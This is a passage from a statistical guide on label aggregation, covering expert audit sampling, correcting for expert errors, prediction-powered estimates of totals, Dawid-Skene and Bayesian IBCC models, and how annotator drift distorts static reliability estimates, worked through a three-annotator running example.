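In the first six weeks of the running example, the total number of items N is 600, of which about 279 are contested and 321 are unanimous. Suppose the expert labels 24 contested items and 6 unanimous ones, picked at random within each group. Each labelled contested item then represents 279/24 = 11.6 items, and each labelled unanimous one represents 321/6 = 53.5. If A is right on 14 of the 24 and on all 6, A's unweighted accuracy is 20/30, or 67%. The weighted accuracy is (14 × 11.6 + 6 × 53.5)/600, or about 81%, close to the true 80%.

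This design is also more precise than choosing 30 items at random, with a standard error of about 5 points instead of 7. The gain depends on the annotators making mistakes independently, because a unanimous label is then almost certain to be right. If they share mistakes, the estimate depends heavily on the six unanimous items, and a single error by A among them would lower it by nearly 9 points.

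The unanimous items still need checking, because mistakes shared by all the annotators can only be found there. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, recommend sending mostly disagreements to the expert while giving every unanimous item some chance of selection. They also advise recording those chances along with the labels. Very small chances can cause large errors. In their hardest simulation, some items had a chance of about 2% and so a weight of about 45, and an estimate that relied on weighting alone was extremely inaccurate in 2 of 200 runs.

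Whether contested items are worth targeting depends on what is being estimated. For an overall average, such as the share of items whose true answer is yes, the evidence favours random selection or something close to it. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 items scored by three AI judges. Choosing items on which the judges disagreed was markedly worse than choosing at random, and choosing items whose average score did not clearly favour either answer made little difference. A rule that used earlier expert labels to learn which items' true answers were hardest to predict saved 10.4% of the expert labels. It started only once 30 expert labels were available, which is half the budget in the running example.

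Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, found much the same on survey data. Checking every item with the same probability gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than a rule that partly favoured items on which the prediction model was uncertain. On three other datasets, using the same probability for every item gave comparable and often better results.

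With a budget of a few dozen expert labels, selecting items at random within each week is a sensible default. It needs no weights if experts check the same share of each week's items, and the sample can serve several purposes.

### When the expert is wrong

Expert mistakes make annotators look less accurate than they are. Suppose that on a yes/no task an annotator is right 90% of the time and the expert 95%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of items and both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. They agree on 86%, so the annotator appears to be 86% accurate.

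If a is the annotator's true accuracy, e the expert's accuracy and m the measured agreement between them, then

m = a × e + (1 − a) × (1 − e), and therefore a = (m + e − 1) / (2e − 1)

In the example, (0.86 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 recovers the 90%. Dividing by 0.90 also widens the margin of error by about 11%.

The formula assumes that the expert's errors are independent of the annotator's, an assumption that often fails on hard items. If the annotator also mislabels every item the expert gets wrong, the two agree on 95% of items, and the formula gives the annotator's accuracy as 100% instead of the true 90%. The project also needs to know e, which it can estimate by having a second expert label some of the same items. Two experts who are each 95% accurate, with independent errors, agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of yes/no items.

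A constant expert error rate makes drift look slightly smaller. B's fall of 40 points in the running example would appear as a fall of 36. A change in the expert's accuracy is more misleading. If it fell from 98% to 90%, an annotator who stayed at 90% would appear to drop from 88% to 82%, and every other annotator who did better than chance would seem to get worse at the same time.

Chew and Williams simulated how expert errors that follow a pattern affect a statistical analysis based on the corrected labels. The simulated expert was wrong on 7.5% of one kind of item and 2.5% of another, or 5% on average. The analysis's 95% confidence intervals then contained the true value only about 78% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same expert would not fix this, because the intervals would narrow around the wrong value.

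### When annotators recognise the check items

A check item measures an annotator's normal work only if the annotator treats it like any other item. Projects therefore usually hide check items among ordinary ones, as *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes. Hiding them stops working when the pool of check items is small, because annotators see the same items again. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), workers notice these repeats and flag them.

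When annotators recognise check items, the checks can understate drift as well as overstate accuracy. Suppose an annotator recognises half of the check items and gets 98% of those right by taking extra care. If the annotator's accuracy on all other items falls from 90% to 70%, measured accuracy on the checks falls only from 94% to 84%, half the real decline.

The simplest way to keep annotators from recognising check items is to choose the expert's items after the annotators have labelled them. This works in the running example, where the expert can pick from each week's finished items, but not when a project wants to give annotators immediate feedback. According to the survey, such feedback lets check items also serve as training. It may well improve the annotators, but it also changes the reliability that the project is trying to measure, and an item is no longer a fair test of an annotator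 who has been told its answer.

Check items are easier to reuse with AI annotators, because a model that handles each item separately does not remember earlier ones. Li kept a fixed set of human-labelled items and had the AI judge score them again at regular intervals. Because the items and their human labels never changed, any shift in the scores had to come from the judge. The method still needed a fairly large set. With 200 items and one re-scoring for every five positions in the stream, it detected a real switch to a newer model version in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items and one re-scoring for every twenty positions, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

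### Holding back labels for an audit

Expert labels used to produce the final labels cannot also give an unbiased measure of the final labels' quality. In semi-supervised aggregation, for example, the model takes the expert's answer as given, so it gets those items right automatically. An audit therefore needs expert labels that were held out from the model.

In the running example, the project could use 36 expert labels for estimation and hold back another 24, two chosen at random from each week. Once the aggregated labels are final, the analyst compares them with the held-back labels separately for each half of the project. Suppose 11 of 12 are right in the first half and 9 of 12 in the second. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 62% to 99.8% and 43% to 95%. These overlap so much that the analyst cannot tell whether quality fell, and could easily miss a serious problem in the second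 half.

Cross-fitting makes better use of the same 60 expert labels. The analyst divides them into five groups of 12 and fits the model five times, leaving out a different group each time. Each fit produces aggregated labels for the group it left out. The audit can then use all 60 expert labels, 30 in each half, and a result of 26 out of 30 gives an interval from 69% to 96%. Each fit uses only 48 expert labels, so the audit may slightly understate the quality of a final model that uses all 60.

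Whichever method the project uses, the audit items should be a random sample from each period. Auditing only contested items would make the final labels look less accurate than they are, unless the analyst applies the weights described above.

### Correcting a total

Some projects need a total more than they need each individual label, such as the number of patients with a disease or the share of comments that are abusive. Counting the aggregated labels gives a biased total if the labels err more often in one direction than in the other. Prediction-powered inference uses expert labels to remove this bias. In its simplest form,

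estimated share = average of all aggregated labels + average of (expert label − aggregated label) on the expert-labelled items

where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Suppose the aggregated labels in the running example say yes for 660 of the 1,200 items, or 55%. On the 60 expert-labelled items, the aggregated label is yes and the expert's is no six times, and the reverse happens three times. The correction is (3 − 6)/60, or −5 percentage points, so the estimate is 50%, or 600 items. Its 95% margin of error is about 117 items. The 60 expert labels alone would give a margin of about 152.

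The expert-labelled items must be a random sample, and the model that produces the aggregated labels must not have used those expert labels. The corrected estimate is then right on average, even when the aggregated labels are badly biased.

Poor aggregated labels can still make the estimate less precise. With balanced classes and equally many errors in both directions, the simple form beats the expert labels alone only if the aggregated labels are more than 75% accurate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that controls how much the aggregated labels count:

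estimated share = λ × (average aggregated label on the other items) + average of (expert label − λ × aggregated label) on the expert-labelled items

Setting λ to 0 ignores the aggregated labels, and a well-chosen λ makes the estimate at least as precise as one based on the expert labels alone. But with few expert labels, the project may not be able to choose λ well. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) points out that inaccurate predictions can make the results worse and adding more of them doesn't necessarily help.

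Combining expert labels with aggregated non-expert labels reduces the number of expert labels needed by a worthwhile but limited amount. To estimate a share near 50% to within 5 points, a project needs about 385 expert labels if it uses only those, or about 230 if it also uses aggregated labels that are 85% accurate with balanced errors. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating these sample sizes in advance. Gao and colleagues extended the approach so that a project can check the confidence interval after every expert label and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, they needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

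Drift makes it important to correct each period separately when the periods have different numbers of expert labels. Suppose the aggregated labels in the running example overstate the share of yes answers by 2 points in the first half, 14 points in the second, and 8 points over the whole project. Under the plan that keeps a reserve for week 7, 48 of the 60 expert labels come from the second half, so pooling them would produce a correction of 11.6 points instead of 8. Correcting each half with its own expert labels and then adding the two totals avoids this error.

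## Estimating constant reliability from partial expert labels

The Dawid-Skene model can estimate annotators' reliability from both the 60 expert labels and the annotators' agreement with each other on the 1,140 items that the expert never saw. Comparing annotators only with the expert labels ignores the information in that agreement. The model assumes constant reliability, which holds in weeks 1 to 6 of the running example, when A is 80% accurate, B 95% and C 70%.

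### The likelihood

The model treats every label as the outcome of two random steps. An item first gets a true class j with probability pⱼ, the share of items in that class. Annotator k then chooses label l with probability πₖ(j, l), the entry for true class j and label l in that annotator's confusion matrix. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, write out the probability of all the labels for the case where the true classes are known. In slightly different notation, it is

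∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ [ pⱼ × ∏ₖ πₖ(j, yᵢₖ) ]^(Tᵢⱼ)

Here yᵢₖ is annotator k's label for item i, and Tᵢⱼ is 1 if item i belongs to class j and 0 otherwise. A term raised to the power 0 becomes 1, so each item contributes only the term for its true class. When nobody knows the true classes, the formula has to add up the possibilities for each item:

L = ∏ᵢ Σⱼ [ pⱼ × ∏ₖ πₖ(j, yᵢₖ) ]

L is the likelihood, and fitting the model means finding the class shares and confusion matrices that maximize it. Multiplying the annotators' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent given the true class.

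### The two steps of EM

Because no formula gives the best values directly, EM starts from a guess at the true classes, usually the majority vote, then alternates between two easy calculations.

The M-step estimates the class shares and confusion matrices as if the current values of Tᵢⱼ were correct:

πₖ(j, l) = (sum of Tᵢⱼ over the items that annotator k labelled l) / (sum of Tᵢⱼ over all items that annotator k labelled)

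pⱼ = (sum of Tᵢⱼ over all items) / (number of items)

The E-step uses these estimates to work out the true classes again:

Tᵢⱼ = pⱼ × ∏ₖ πₖ(j, yᵢₖ) / Σₘ [ pₘ × ∏ₖ πₖ(m, yᵢₖ) ]

Tᵢⱼ is now a probability between 0 and 1. The two steps repeat until the values stop changing.

For a yes/no task the E-step is easier to follow in log-odds, where each label adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Take an item from weeks 1 to 6 that A and C label yes and B labels no, and use the true accuracies:

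- A's yes adds ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386.
- C's yes adds ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.847.
- B's no subtracts ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944.

The total is −0.711, so the probability of yes is 1/(1 + e^0.711), or 33%. If the classes were not equally common, the total would also include ln(p_yes/p_no). B's label has more weight than the other two combined, so B's answer is always the more probable one in these weeks.

The item then enters the next M-step as 0.33 of a yes item and 0.67 of a no item:

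| Label | Added to the row for true "yes" | Added to the row for true "no" |
|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 0.33 of a correct label | 0.67 of a wrong label |
| B: no | 0.33 of a wrong label | 0.67 of a correct label |
| C: yes | 0.33 of a correct label | 0.67 of a wrong label |

The true accuracies are unknown at the start, so an analyst has to estimate them starting from the majority vote. If every combination of labels occurs exactly as often as the true accuracies imply, the first M-step gives 85.5% for A, 91.5% for B and 76.5% for C. The estimates for A and C are too high because each annotator helps decide the majority vote used as the answer key. With these estimates, the disputed item has a 64% probability of yes. Further rounds lower it to 56%, 52% and then just under 50%, and it keeps falling slowly towards 33%. Majority vote is right on 92.1% of the items, and the fully fitted model on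 95%.

Stopping early can therefore leave some items with the wrong label, and so can rounding. Sinha and colleagues propose a faster version that sets the probability of the most probable class to 1 and the others to 0 after every E-step. On standard datasets, they found it up to about eight times as fast as the original, with similar accuracy. In the running example, though, it would stop after one round with accuracy still at 92.1%, because rounding 64% up to a definite yes gives back the majority vote.

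### Holding the expert's answers fixed

Expert labels require one change to the E-step. For an item the expert has labelled, Tᵢⱼ stays at 1 for the expert's class and 0 for every other class, whatever the annotators chose. The E-step still updates the probabilities of all other items in each round, and the M-step still counts the expert-labelled items. Simpson's doctoral thesis, *Combined Decision Making with Multiple Agents* (2014), handles known labels this way.

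If the expert labels the disputed item yes, it counts as one whole yes item, so A and C each gain a full correct label and B gains a full error.

EM's result depends on its starting values here too. Suppose a project has 1,200 items, 60 of them expert-labelled, and three annotators who have misunderstood which answer means yes, so that each is right on only 20% of items, with independent errors. If EM starts from majority vote, it converges to an estimated accuracy of about 75% for each annotator and gets roughly nine in ten of the remaining items wrong. The expert labels are inconsistent with this estimate, but the other 1,140 items outnumber them in every M-step. If EM instead estimates its first confusion matrices from the 60 expert-labelled items alone, its accuracy estimates start near 20% and it gets roughly nine in ten of the remaining items right. A project with expert labels should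 therefore use them for the starting values as well.

### What expert labels add

Without expert labels, neither the likelihood nor a count of agreements is enough to identify which class is which. The labels in weeks 1 to 6 are exactly as probable under accuracies of 80%, 95% and 70% as under accuracies of 20%, 5% and 30% with every true class swapped. Statisticians call this problem label switching.

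A few expert labels are enough to decide between the two sets of accuracies. If all three annotators label an item yes and the expert agrees, the probability of those three labels is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.532 under the first set and 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.003 under the second, so this one item favours the first set by 177 to 1. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues used a random sample of about five expert-labelled items per class to match up the classes after fitting (*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*).

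Expert labels also help when few annotators label each item. Two annotators answering yes/no questions can produce four combinations of labels, whose frequencies provide three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns (the share of yes items and two correct-answer rates for each annotator), so many different sets of values fit the data equally well. With three annotators, there are eight combinations, which provide seven independent numbers, and the model has seven unknowns. The running example therefore has just enough overlap for the model to work, but not enough to test its assumptions. With one label per item, the project can learn about its annotators only from the expert's labels.

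In their review of earlier research, Braylan and colleagues also report that even a few expert labels can improve aggregation, especially when few annotators label each item. They cite an argument that expert labels are essential when annotators are generally unreliable or share a systematic bias. In their own tests on more complex labels, such as translations and outlines drawn on images, expert labels helped most where sparse data made annotators' ability hard to estimate.

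When overlap is plentiful, extra expert labels may add almost nothing. Simpson simulated nine annotators on a yes/no task, five informative and four who mostly gave the wrong answer. Each setting had 25 simulated datasets of 1,000 items, and the number of known labels ranged from 0 to 25. Simpson measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A Bayesian version of Dawid-Skene scored between about 0.980 and 0.984 however many known labels it had.

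Conditions in that experiment favoured a model without expert labels. Every item had nine labels, most annotators were informative, and the model's starting assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong already determined which class was which. The result is weak evidence about how such a model would perform in a project with three annotators.

In another simulation, Simpson used only five annotators and reversed the answers of more and more of them. The Bayesian model's AUC stayed almost constant even when all five were reversed, while majority vote ranked the items backwards. Since the model started out favouring correct annotators, only the known labels could have shown that all five were reversed.

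### How much weight to give them

An ordinary M-step counts every item once, so 60 expert-labelled items among 1,200 contribute 5% of the counts. This weight is right if the model's assumptions hold, because the other items also provide sound evidence about the annotators. But the other items can bias the estimates if the assumptions fail, and 60 expert labels may be too few to correct that bias.

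An analyst can make each expert-labelled item count w times in the M-step. The expert's share of the counts is then 60w / (60w + 1,140):

| Weight w | Expert's share of the counts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 19 | 50% |

Giving the expert-labelled items extra weight makes the estimates noisier. Even if the true classes of the other 1,140 items were certain, raising w from 1 to 19 would increase the standard error of A's estimated accuracy from about 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points. As w grows without limit, the standard error approaches about 5 points, because the estimate then depends only on the 60 expert labels.

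Extra weight also cannot repair every failed assumption. Suppose that A is 80% accurate and B 95% for the whole project, but C secretly copies every label from A. Without expert labels, the model concludes that A and C never make mistakes and that B is right 77% of the time. Its final labels are simply A's, with 80% accuracy, although B alone would have given 95%. When A and C say yes and B says no, the correct probability of yes is 17%. The fitted model gives very different figures:

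| Weight on expert labels | Estimated accuracy of A and C | Estimated accuracy of B | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 19 | 89% | 87% | about 90% |
| Expert labels only | 80% | 95% | 46% |

These figures assume that A gets 48 of the 60 expert-labelled items right and B gets 57. Giving the expert labels more weight brings the estimated accuracies closer to the truth. But the E-step still counts A's opinion twice, so even correct accuracies give 46% instead of 17%. The better remedy is to drop either A or C, because they always agree, even on items that the expert shows they got wrong.

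Simpson found a similar result when adding exact copies of one annotator to a group of five. With six copies, the average AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.82 under one method of fitting the model. Simpson suggests removing highly correlated annotators beforehand.

How the project chose items for the expert matters more as the weight w rises. At w = 1, sending the expert mostly contested items doesn't bias the fit, provided that the model is otherwise correct and the choice depended only on the annotators' labels. The unanimous items are still in the data and balance the contested ones. At higher weights, the contested items count for too much, and good annotators again look poor.

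To choose w, an analyst can try several values and compare how well the model predicts expert labels left out of the fit. With only 60 expert labels, this will rule out badly wrong weights but won't separate 5 from 10. Without a reason to doubt the model, a weight of 1 is a sensible starting point. If raising the weight to 10 changes the final labels a lot, that suggests the expert labels conflict with the rest of the data.

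### Pseudo-counts and the Bayesian version

EM can be far too confident about annotators with short records. If an annotator has labelled only three items whose true label is "no", and got all three right, EM estimates their error rate on such items as zero. If that annotator then labels another item "yes", the model gives "yes" a probability of 1, whatever the other annotators chose.

Pseudo-counts prevent this. They are imaginary earlier labels that the M-step adds to the real ones:

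πₖ(j, l) = [ αₖ(j, l) + Nₖ(j, l) ] / Σₘ [ αₖ(j, m) + Nₖ(j, m) ]

Nₖ(j, l) is the count from the data, with uncertain items counted as fractions, and αₖ(j, l) is the pseudo-count. In the simulations, Simpson used pseudo-counts of 12 for each correct entry and 8 for each wrong one, as if each annotator had already labelled 20 items of each class and got 60% right. After three correct answers out of three, an annotator's estimated accuracy is 15/23, or 65%, instead of 100%. After 300 out of 300, it is 312/320, or 97.5%, so the pseudo-counts have little effect.

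These pseudo-counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. The pseudo-counts can differ between annotators, so a project can start with more confidence in a trained nurse than in a new volunteer.

Pseudo-counts can also come from the data. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding* (Carpenter, 2011) combined known expert labels with priors for each annotator's sensitivity and specificity, which were estimated from the whole group. Estimating priors this way works best when there are many annotators, each with few labels, and three annotators are too few to show what reliability is typical.

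Independent Bayesian Classifier Combination (IBCC) is the fully Bayesian version of Dawid-Skene. It uses the same likelihood, with Dirichlet priors on the class proportions and on each row of every confusion matrix. IBCC estimates a distribution over each confusion matrix rather than a single best value, so the probabilities for the true classes account for how little is known about some annotators.

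No exact formula exists for these distributions either. One solution, Gibbs sampling, draws thousands of random values for the true classes and confusion matrices and averages them. Variational estimation is faster. It approximates the uncertainty about the true classes and the uncertainty about the confusion matrices as two separate distributions, then updates each in turn. The procedure looks much like EM, and expert labels stay fixed in the same way. The main difference is that the E-step replaces ln πₖ(j, l) with its average over the plausible values,

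ψ(aₖ(j, l)) − ψ(Σₘ aₖ(j, m))

where aₖ(j, l) is the pseudo-count plus the count from the data, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large numbers. With totals of 12 and 8, the two entries in a row have averages of 0.60 and 0.40, but the E-step works with about 0.59 and 0.38. With totals of 120 and 80 the difference almost disappears. A class on which an annotator has a short record therefore gets slightly less support from that annotator's labels.

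Each full update also raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the observed labels, so if the bound falls, the code has a bug.

### Accuracy on real and simulated labels

Simpson and colleagues tested IBCC on judgements of 963 possible supernovae by 1,705 volunteers in the Galaxy Zoo Supernovae project. Variational IBCC reached an AUC of 0.984, compared with 0.781 for majority vote and 0.754 for the average of the volunteers' scores, which was the method the project was using. Variational estimation took 13 seconds, while Gibbs sampling took 349 seconds. These results come from the static model, although the paper also introduces a dynamic version of IBCC.

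The result also relied on a large set of expert labels. Simpson and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, hiding the true labels of one fifth of the items at a time, so IBCC had the true labels of about 770 items whenever it predicted the other 190 or so. Majority vote did not use those labels, so part of the gap reflects IBCC's extra information. The volunteers' answers also had three levels, and majority vote counted "possibly a supernova" as a full yes, while IBCC could learn how each volunteer used that answer.

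The choice of items probably helped as well. Simpson and colleagues first picked volunteers who had classified at least 50 examples of each class, and then kept only items that at least ten of these volunteers had seen. Simpson's thesis reports lower figures for other selections from the same project, and for a sister project in which volunteers looked for merging galaxies:

| Data | Items | Variational IBCC | Majority vote | Average score |
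|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supernovae, 2012 selection | 963 | 0.984 | 0.781 | 0.754 |
| Supernovae, equal classes (four datasets) | 660 each | 0.897 | 0.620 | 0.654 |
| Supernovae, 23% positive | 1,421 | 0.824 | 0.633 | 0.672 |
| Galaxy mergers, equal classes | 3,257 | 0.771 | 0.655 | 0.718 |

IBCC did best in every row, but its lead over the average score shrank to about 0.05 on the merger data. The three later tests used ten-fold cross-validation, so the model had the true labels of 90% of the items. None of the four tests measured how IBCC would do on these projects with 60 known labels.

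*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* simulated label aggregation without any expert labels, relying only on the overlap between annotators. Dawid-Skene beat majority vote by six to seven percentage points, averaged over 60 runs. The simulations used 1,500 items and 12 annotators, of whom five were 85% to 97% accurate, five were 58% to 72% accurate, and two were 35% to 50% accurate.

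The simulations also tested a simpler rule for rewarding reliable annotators, taken from a real price-coding system. Each annotator starts with a weight of 1, gains 0.1 for agreeing with the weighted majority and loses 0.1 for disagreeing, within limits of 0 and 2. With three votes per item, this rule did no better than plain majority vote, and with seven it did only about two points better. Anyone who agrees with the majority more than half the time eventually drifts up to the limit, so the best and the mediocre annotators both ended with a typical weight of 2. Under log-odds weighting, a 90% accurate annotator should count about three and a half times as much as a 65% accurate one.

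Better labels also produced better classifiers. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* trained a classifier on the combined labels, using short runs of letters as input. With three votes per item, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.956 after majority vote and 0.973 after Dawid-Skene, compared with 0.997 when trained on perfect labels. A simpler classifier that used only whole words improved by less than 0.01, because its own limitations affected its score more than errors in the training labels did.

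On real data the gains are less consistent. Paun and colleagues compared a Bayesian version of Dawid-Skene with majority vote on four language datasets, without giving it expert labels during fitting. The model raised accuracy from 90% to 92% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 88% to 94% on labels from an online game, many of which came from careless players. It gained almost nothing on two smaller datasets, in one of which majority vote was already 99% accurate.

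Paun and colleagues also tested a version that estimated its priors from the whole group of annotators. It did slightly better than the basic model on the sentence task, at 93%, but scored only 89% on the game data. The game had a few very good players, who produced most of the labels, and many much weaker ones. A prior built around one typical kind of annotator fits neither group.

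## What goes wrong when a static model meets changing annotators

In the running example, a static model suits A and C, whose accuracy never changes. B's accuracy falls from 95% to 55% after week 6, and a static model fitted to all 1,200 items estimates it at 75%, the average of the two.

### The running example, solved

Each annotator's label carries the log-odds weight from the E-step, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is their accuracy. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, prove that these weights are optimal if errors are independent, the classes are equally common and the accuracies are correct. The weights in the running example are:

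| Accuracies used | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static fit | 1.386 | 1.099 | 0.847 |
| True, weeks 1 to 6 | 1.386 | 2.944 | 0.847 |
| True, weeks 7 to 12 | 1.386 | 0.201 | 0.847 |

With the static weights, any two annotators outweigh the third, so the static model always gives the same answer as majority vote. Even B and C, the weakest pair, have a combined weight of 1.946 against A's 1.386. With the true weights, B outweighs A and C together in the first half (2.944 against 2.233), and A outweighs B and C together in the second (1.386 against 1.048).

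Majority vote is right when at least two of the three annotators are right, which can happen in four ways. The probabilities of these four cases add up to 0.532 + 0.228 + 0.133 + 0.028 = 92.1% in weeks 1 to 6, and 0.308 + 0.252 + 0.132 + 0.077 = 76.9% in weeks 7 to 12.

| Weights | Final label follows | Weeks 1 to 6 | Weeks 7 to 12 | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static fit | the majority | 92.1% | 76.9% | 84.5% |
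| Following B's change | B, then A | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Fixed from early expert labels | B | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Fixed from late expert labels | A | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Ignoring B's change loses only 36 correct labels out of 1,200, but measuring B carefully at the start and then trusting that measurement loses 150. These figures assume that the analyst knows the accuracies exactly, so the real gain from tracking B's change would be somewhat smaller.

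The static model's probabilities are further off than its labels. The next table shows the probability that the majority's answer is right:

| Votes | Static model | True, weeks 1 to 6 | True, weeks 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 96.6% | 99.4% | 91.9% |
| A and B against C | 83.7% | 97.0% | 67.7% |
| A and C against B | 75.7% | 32.9% | 88.4% |
| B and C against A | 63.6% | 91.7% | 41.6% |

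In the second half of the project, the model gives its final labels an average probability of 82.0%, but only 76.9% of them are correct. In the first half it is underconfident, with an average probability of 87.0% when 92.1% of the labels are correct. Over all twelve weeks both figures are 84.5%, so the probabilities look accurate on average, and an audit would reveal the problem only if it checked each period separately.

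### Why one drifting annotator leaves independence intact

The static model gets B's average accuracy right, even though it wrongly assumes that B's accuracy is constant, because only B changes. A makes mistakes equally often in both halves of the project, so knowing that A mislabelled an item doesn't help predict which half the item came from, or whether B mislabelled it too. Conditional independence therefore still holds in the pooled data, with B's average accuracy in place of a constant one.

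Agreement rates show the same thing in numbers. Let s = 2p − 1, so that s is 0 for an annotator who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, use the fact that, for two annotators with independent errors,

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = s₁ × s₂

A has s = 0.6, C has s = 0.4, and B goes from 0.9 to 0.1. The products are:

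| Pair | Weeks 1 to 6 | Weeks 7 to 12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| B and C | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| A and C | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The static model has only the averages to work with. Multiplying the two products that involve B and dividing by the third leaves s squared for B:

s_B = √(0.30 × 0.20 / 0.24) = 0.5

This corresponds to an accuracy of 75%. The same calculation gives 80% for A and 70% for C. With three annotators, balanced classes and balanced errors, the best Dawid-Skene fit reproduces these agreement rates exactly, so it gives the same accuracies.

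### When several annotators drift

Suppose all three annotators fall from 90% to 60% accuracy halfway through, and their errors are independent within each half. A mistake by one of them has an 80% chance of coming from the second half, because mistakes are four times as common there. The chance that a second annotator is also wrong on that item is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%, compared with 25% for an item picked at random. The errors are therefore correlated in the pooled data.

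The product for every pair is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the first half and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 in the second, or 0.34 on average. The static estimate of s is √0.34 = 0.583, which gives an accuracy of 79% instead of the true average of 75%. The final labels are the same as with correct weights, since all three annotators are equally accurate at any time. But the model's predicted accuracy for these labels is 88.8%, while their actual accuracy is 81.0%. Unlike in the running example, the probabilities are too high even over the whole project.

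Drift in opposite directions does more damage to the labels. Suppose A stays at 80%, B falls from 90% to 60% and C rises from 60% to 90%:

- For A and B, the product falls from 0.48 to 0.12. For A and C, it rises from 0.12 to 0.48. Both average 0.30.
- For B and C, it is 0.16 in both halves.

The estimated s for A is √(0.30 × 0.30 / 0.16) = 0.75, or 87.5% accuracy. For B and C it is √(0.30 × 0.16 / 0.30) = 0.4, or 70%, although each is 75% accurate on average. B and C seldom make mistakes on the same items, so they agree less often than two steady 75% annotators would, and the model fits this lower agreement by underestimating their accuracy.

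With these estimates, A's weight (1.946) exceeds the combined weights of B and C (1.695), so the final labels are the same as A's and are 80% accurate. The static model does worse than majority vote, which doesn't model reliability and would have been 87.6% accurate. Weights that followed the changes would have given 90% accuracy.

Both errors follow from one identity:

average of (s₁ × s₂) = (average s₁) × (average s₂) + covariance of s₁ and s₂ over time

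The covariance is positive when two annotators improve or decline together (+0.09 in the first example) and negative when they move in opposite directions (−0.09 in the second). It is zero if either annotator's reliability is constant, and close to zero, on average, in a large group whose members change for unrelated reasons.

A poor fit normally shows that an assumption has failed. With three annotators, however, the static model has enough free parameters to fit the pooled labels perfectly in both examples, so the analyst can't detect the failure this way. A fourth annotator barely helps. If the accuracy of all four fell from 90% to 60%, they would all agree on 40.6% of items, while a static model matched to their pairwise agreement predicts 39.4%. With 1,200 items, that gap is smaller than its standard error.

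### Static models in experiments with drift

Simpson tested the static model IBCC on simulated annotators who switched between 84.6% accuracy and pure guessing. Each of 25 datasets had 1,000 items, 25 known labels and 15 annotators, of whom only three were informative at the start. The figures are AUCs:

| Method | No changes | 15 sudden changes | 15 gradual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the annotators' answers | 0.843 | 0.887 | 0.918 |
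| Static IBCC | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.911 |
| Dynamic IBCC | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

When annotators' reliability changed suddenly, the static model went from ranking the items perfectly to ranking them less well than a plain average of the labels did. Its predicted probabilities were still more accurate than the average, with a Brier score (mean squared error, where lower is better) of 0.076 against 0.221.

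Mazzetto and colleagues found a similar loss with real images and artificial drift. The task was to tell horses and sheep from giraffes and bobcats, and the annotators were six image classifiers that detected attributes such as spots. Every 4,000 images, the researchers changed which animals were common within each group. Weights estimated from all past images gave 55.5% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for majority vote. A method that adjusted how many past images it used reached 62.5%.

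Static models have lost much less on data without artificial drift. On the Galaxy Zoo supernova data, Simpson found that allowing for change raised the AUC only from 0.897 to 0.900 on one selection of items and from 0.824 to 0.837 on another. Both gains are smaller than the variation between test runs. Mazzetto and colleagues also labelled the frames of a tennis broadcast with six automatic sources. Weights based on a long stretch of past frames worked well on the original data, in which the researchers think a few sources were accurate throughout. The weights stopped working well when the researchers began shuffling the sources' names at random, about once every 1,000 frames.

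The supernova volunteers' reliability changed, in some cases a lot, but Simpson found no pattern common to all of them. Unrelated changes in a large group mostly cancel out in the covariances, which may be why the static model still worked well. The model also had the true labels of most of the items. A project with three annotators and 60 expert labels has neither advantage, so these results are only weak evidence that a static model would work for it.

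### Shared drift that leaves no trace in the labels

When all three annotators fall from 90% to 60% and their errors stay independent within each half, their agreement drops from 82% to 52%. A weekly plot would show the drop clearly. Other kinds of shared drift leave agreement unchanged.

The simplest case is a reversal. Agreement rates cannot reveal it, because s₁ × s₂ stays the same when both signs change. Mazzetto and colleagues therefore have to assume that every annotator is always better than chance.

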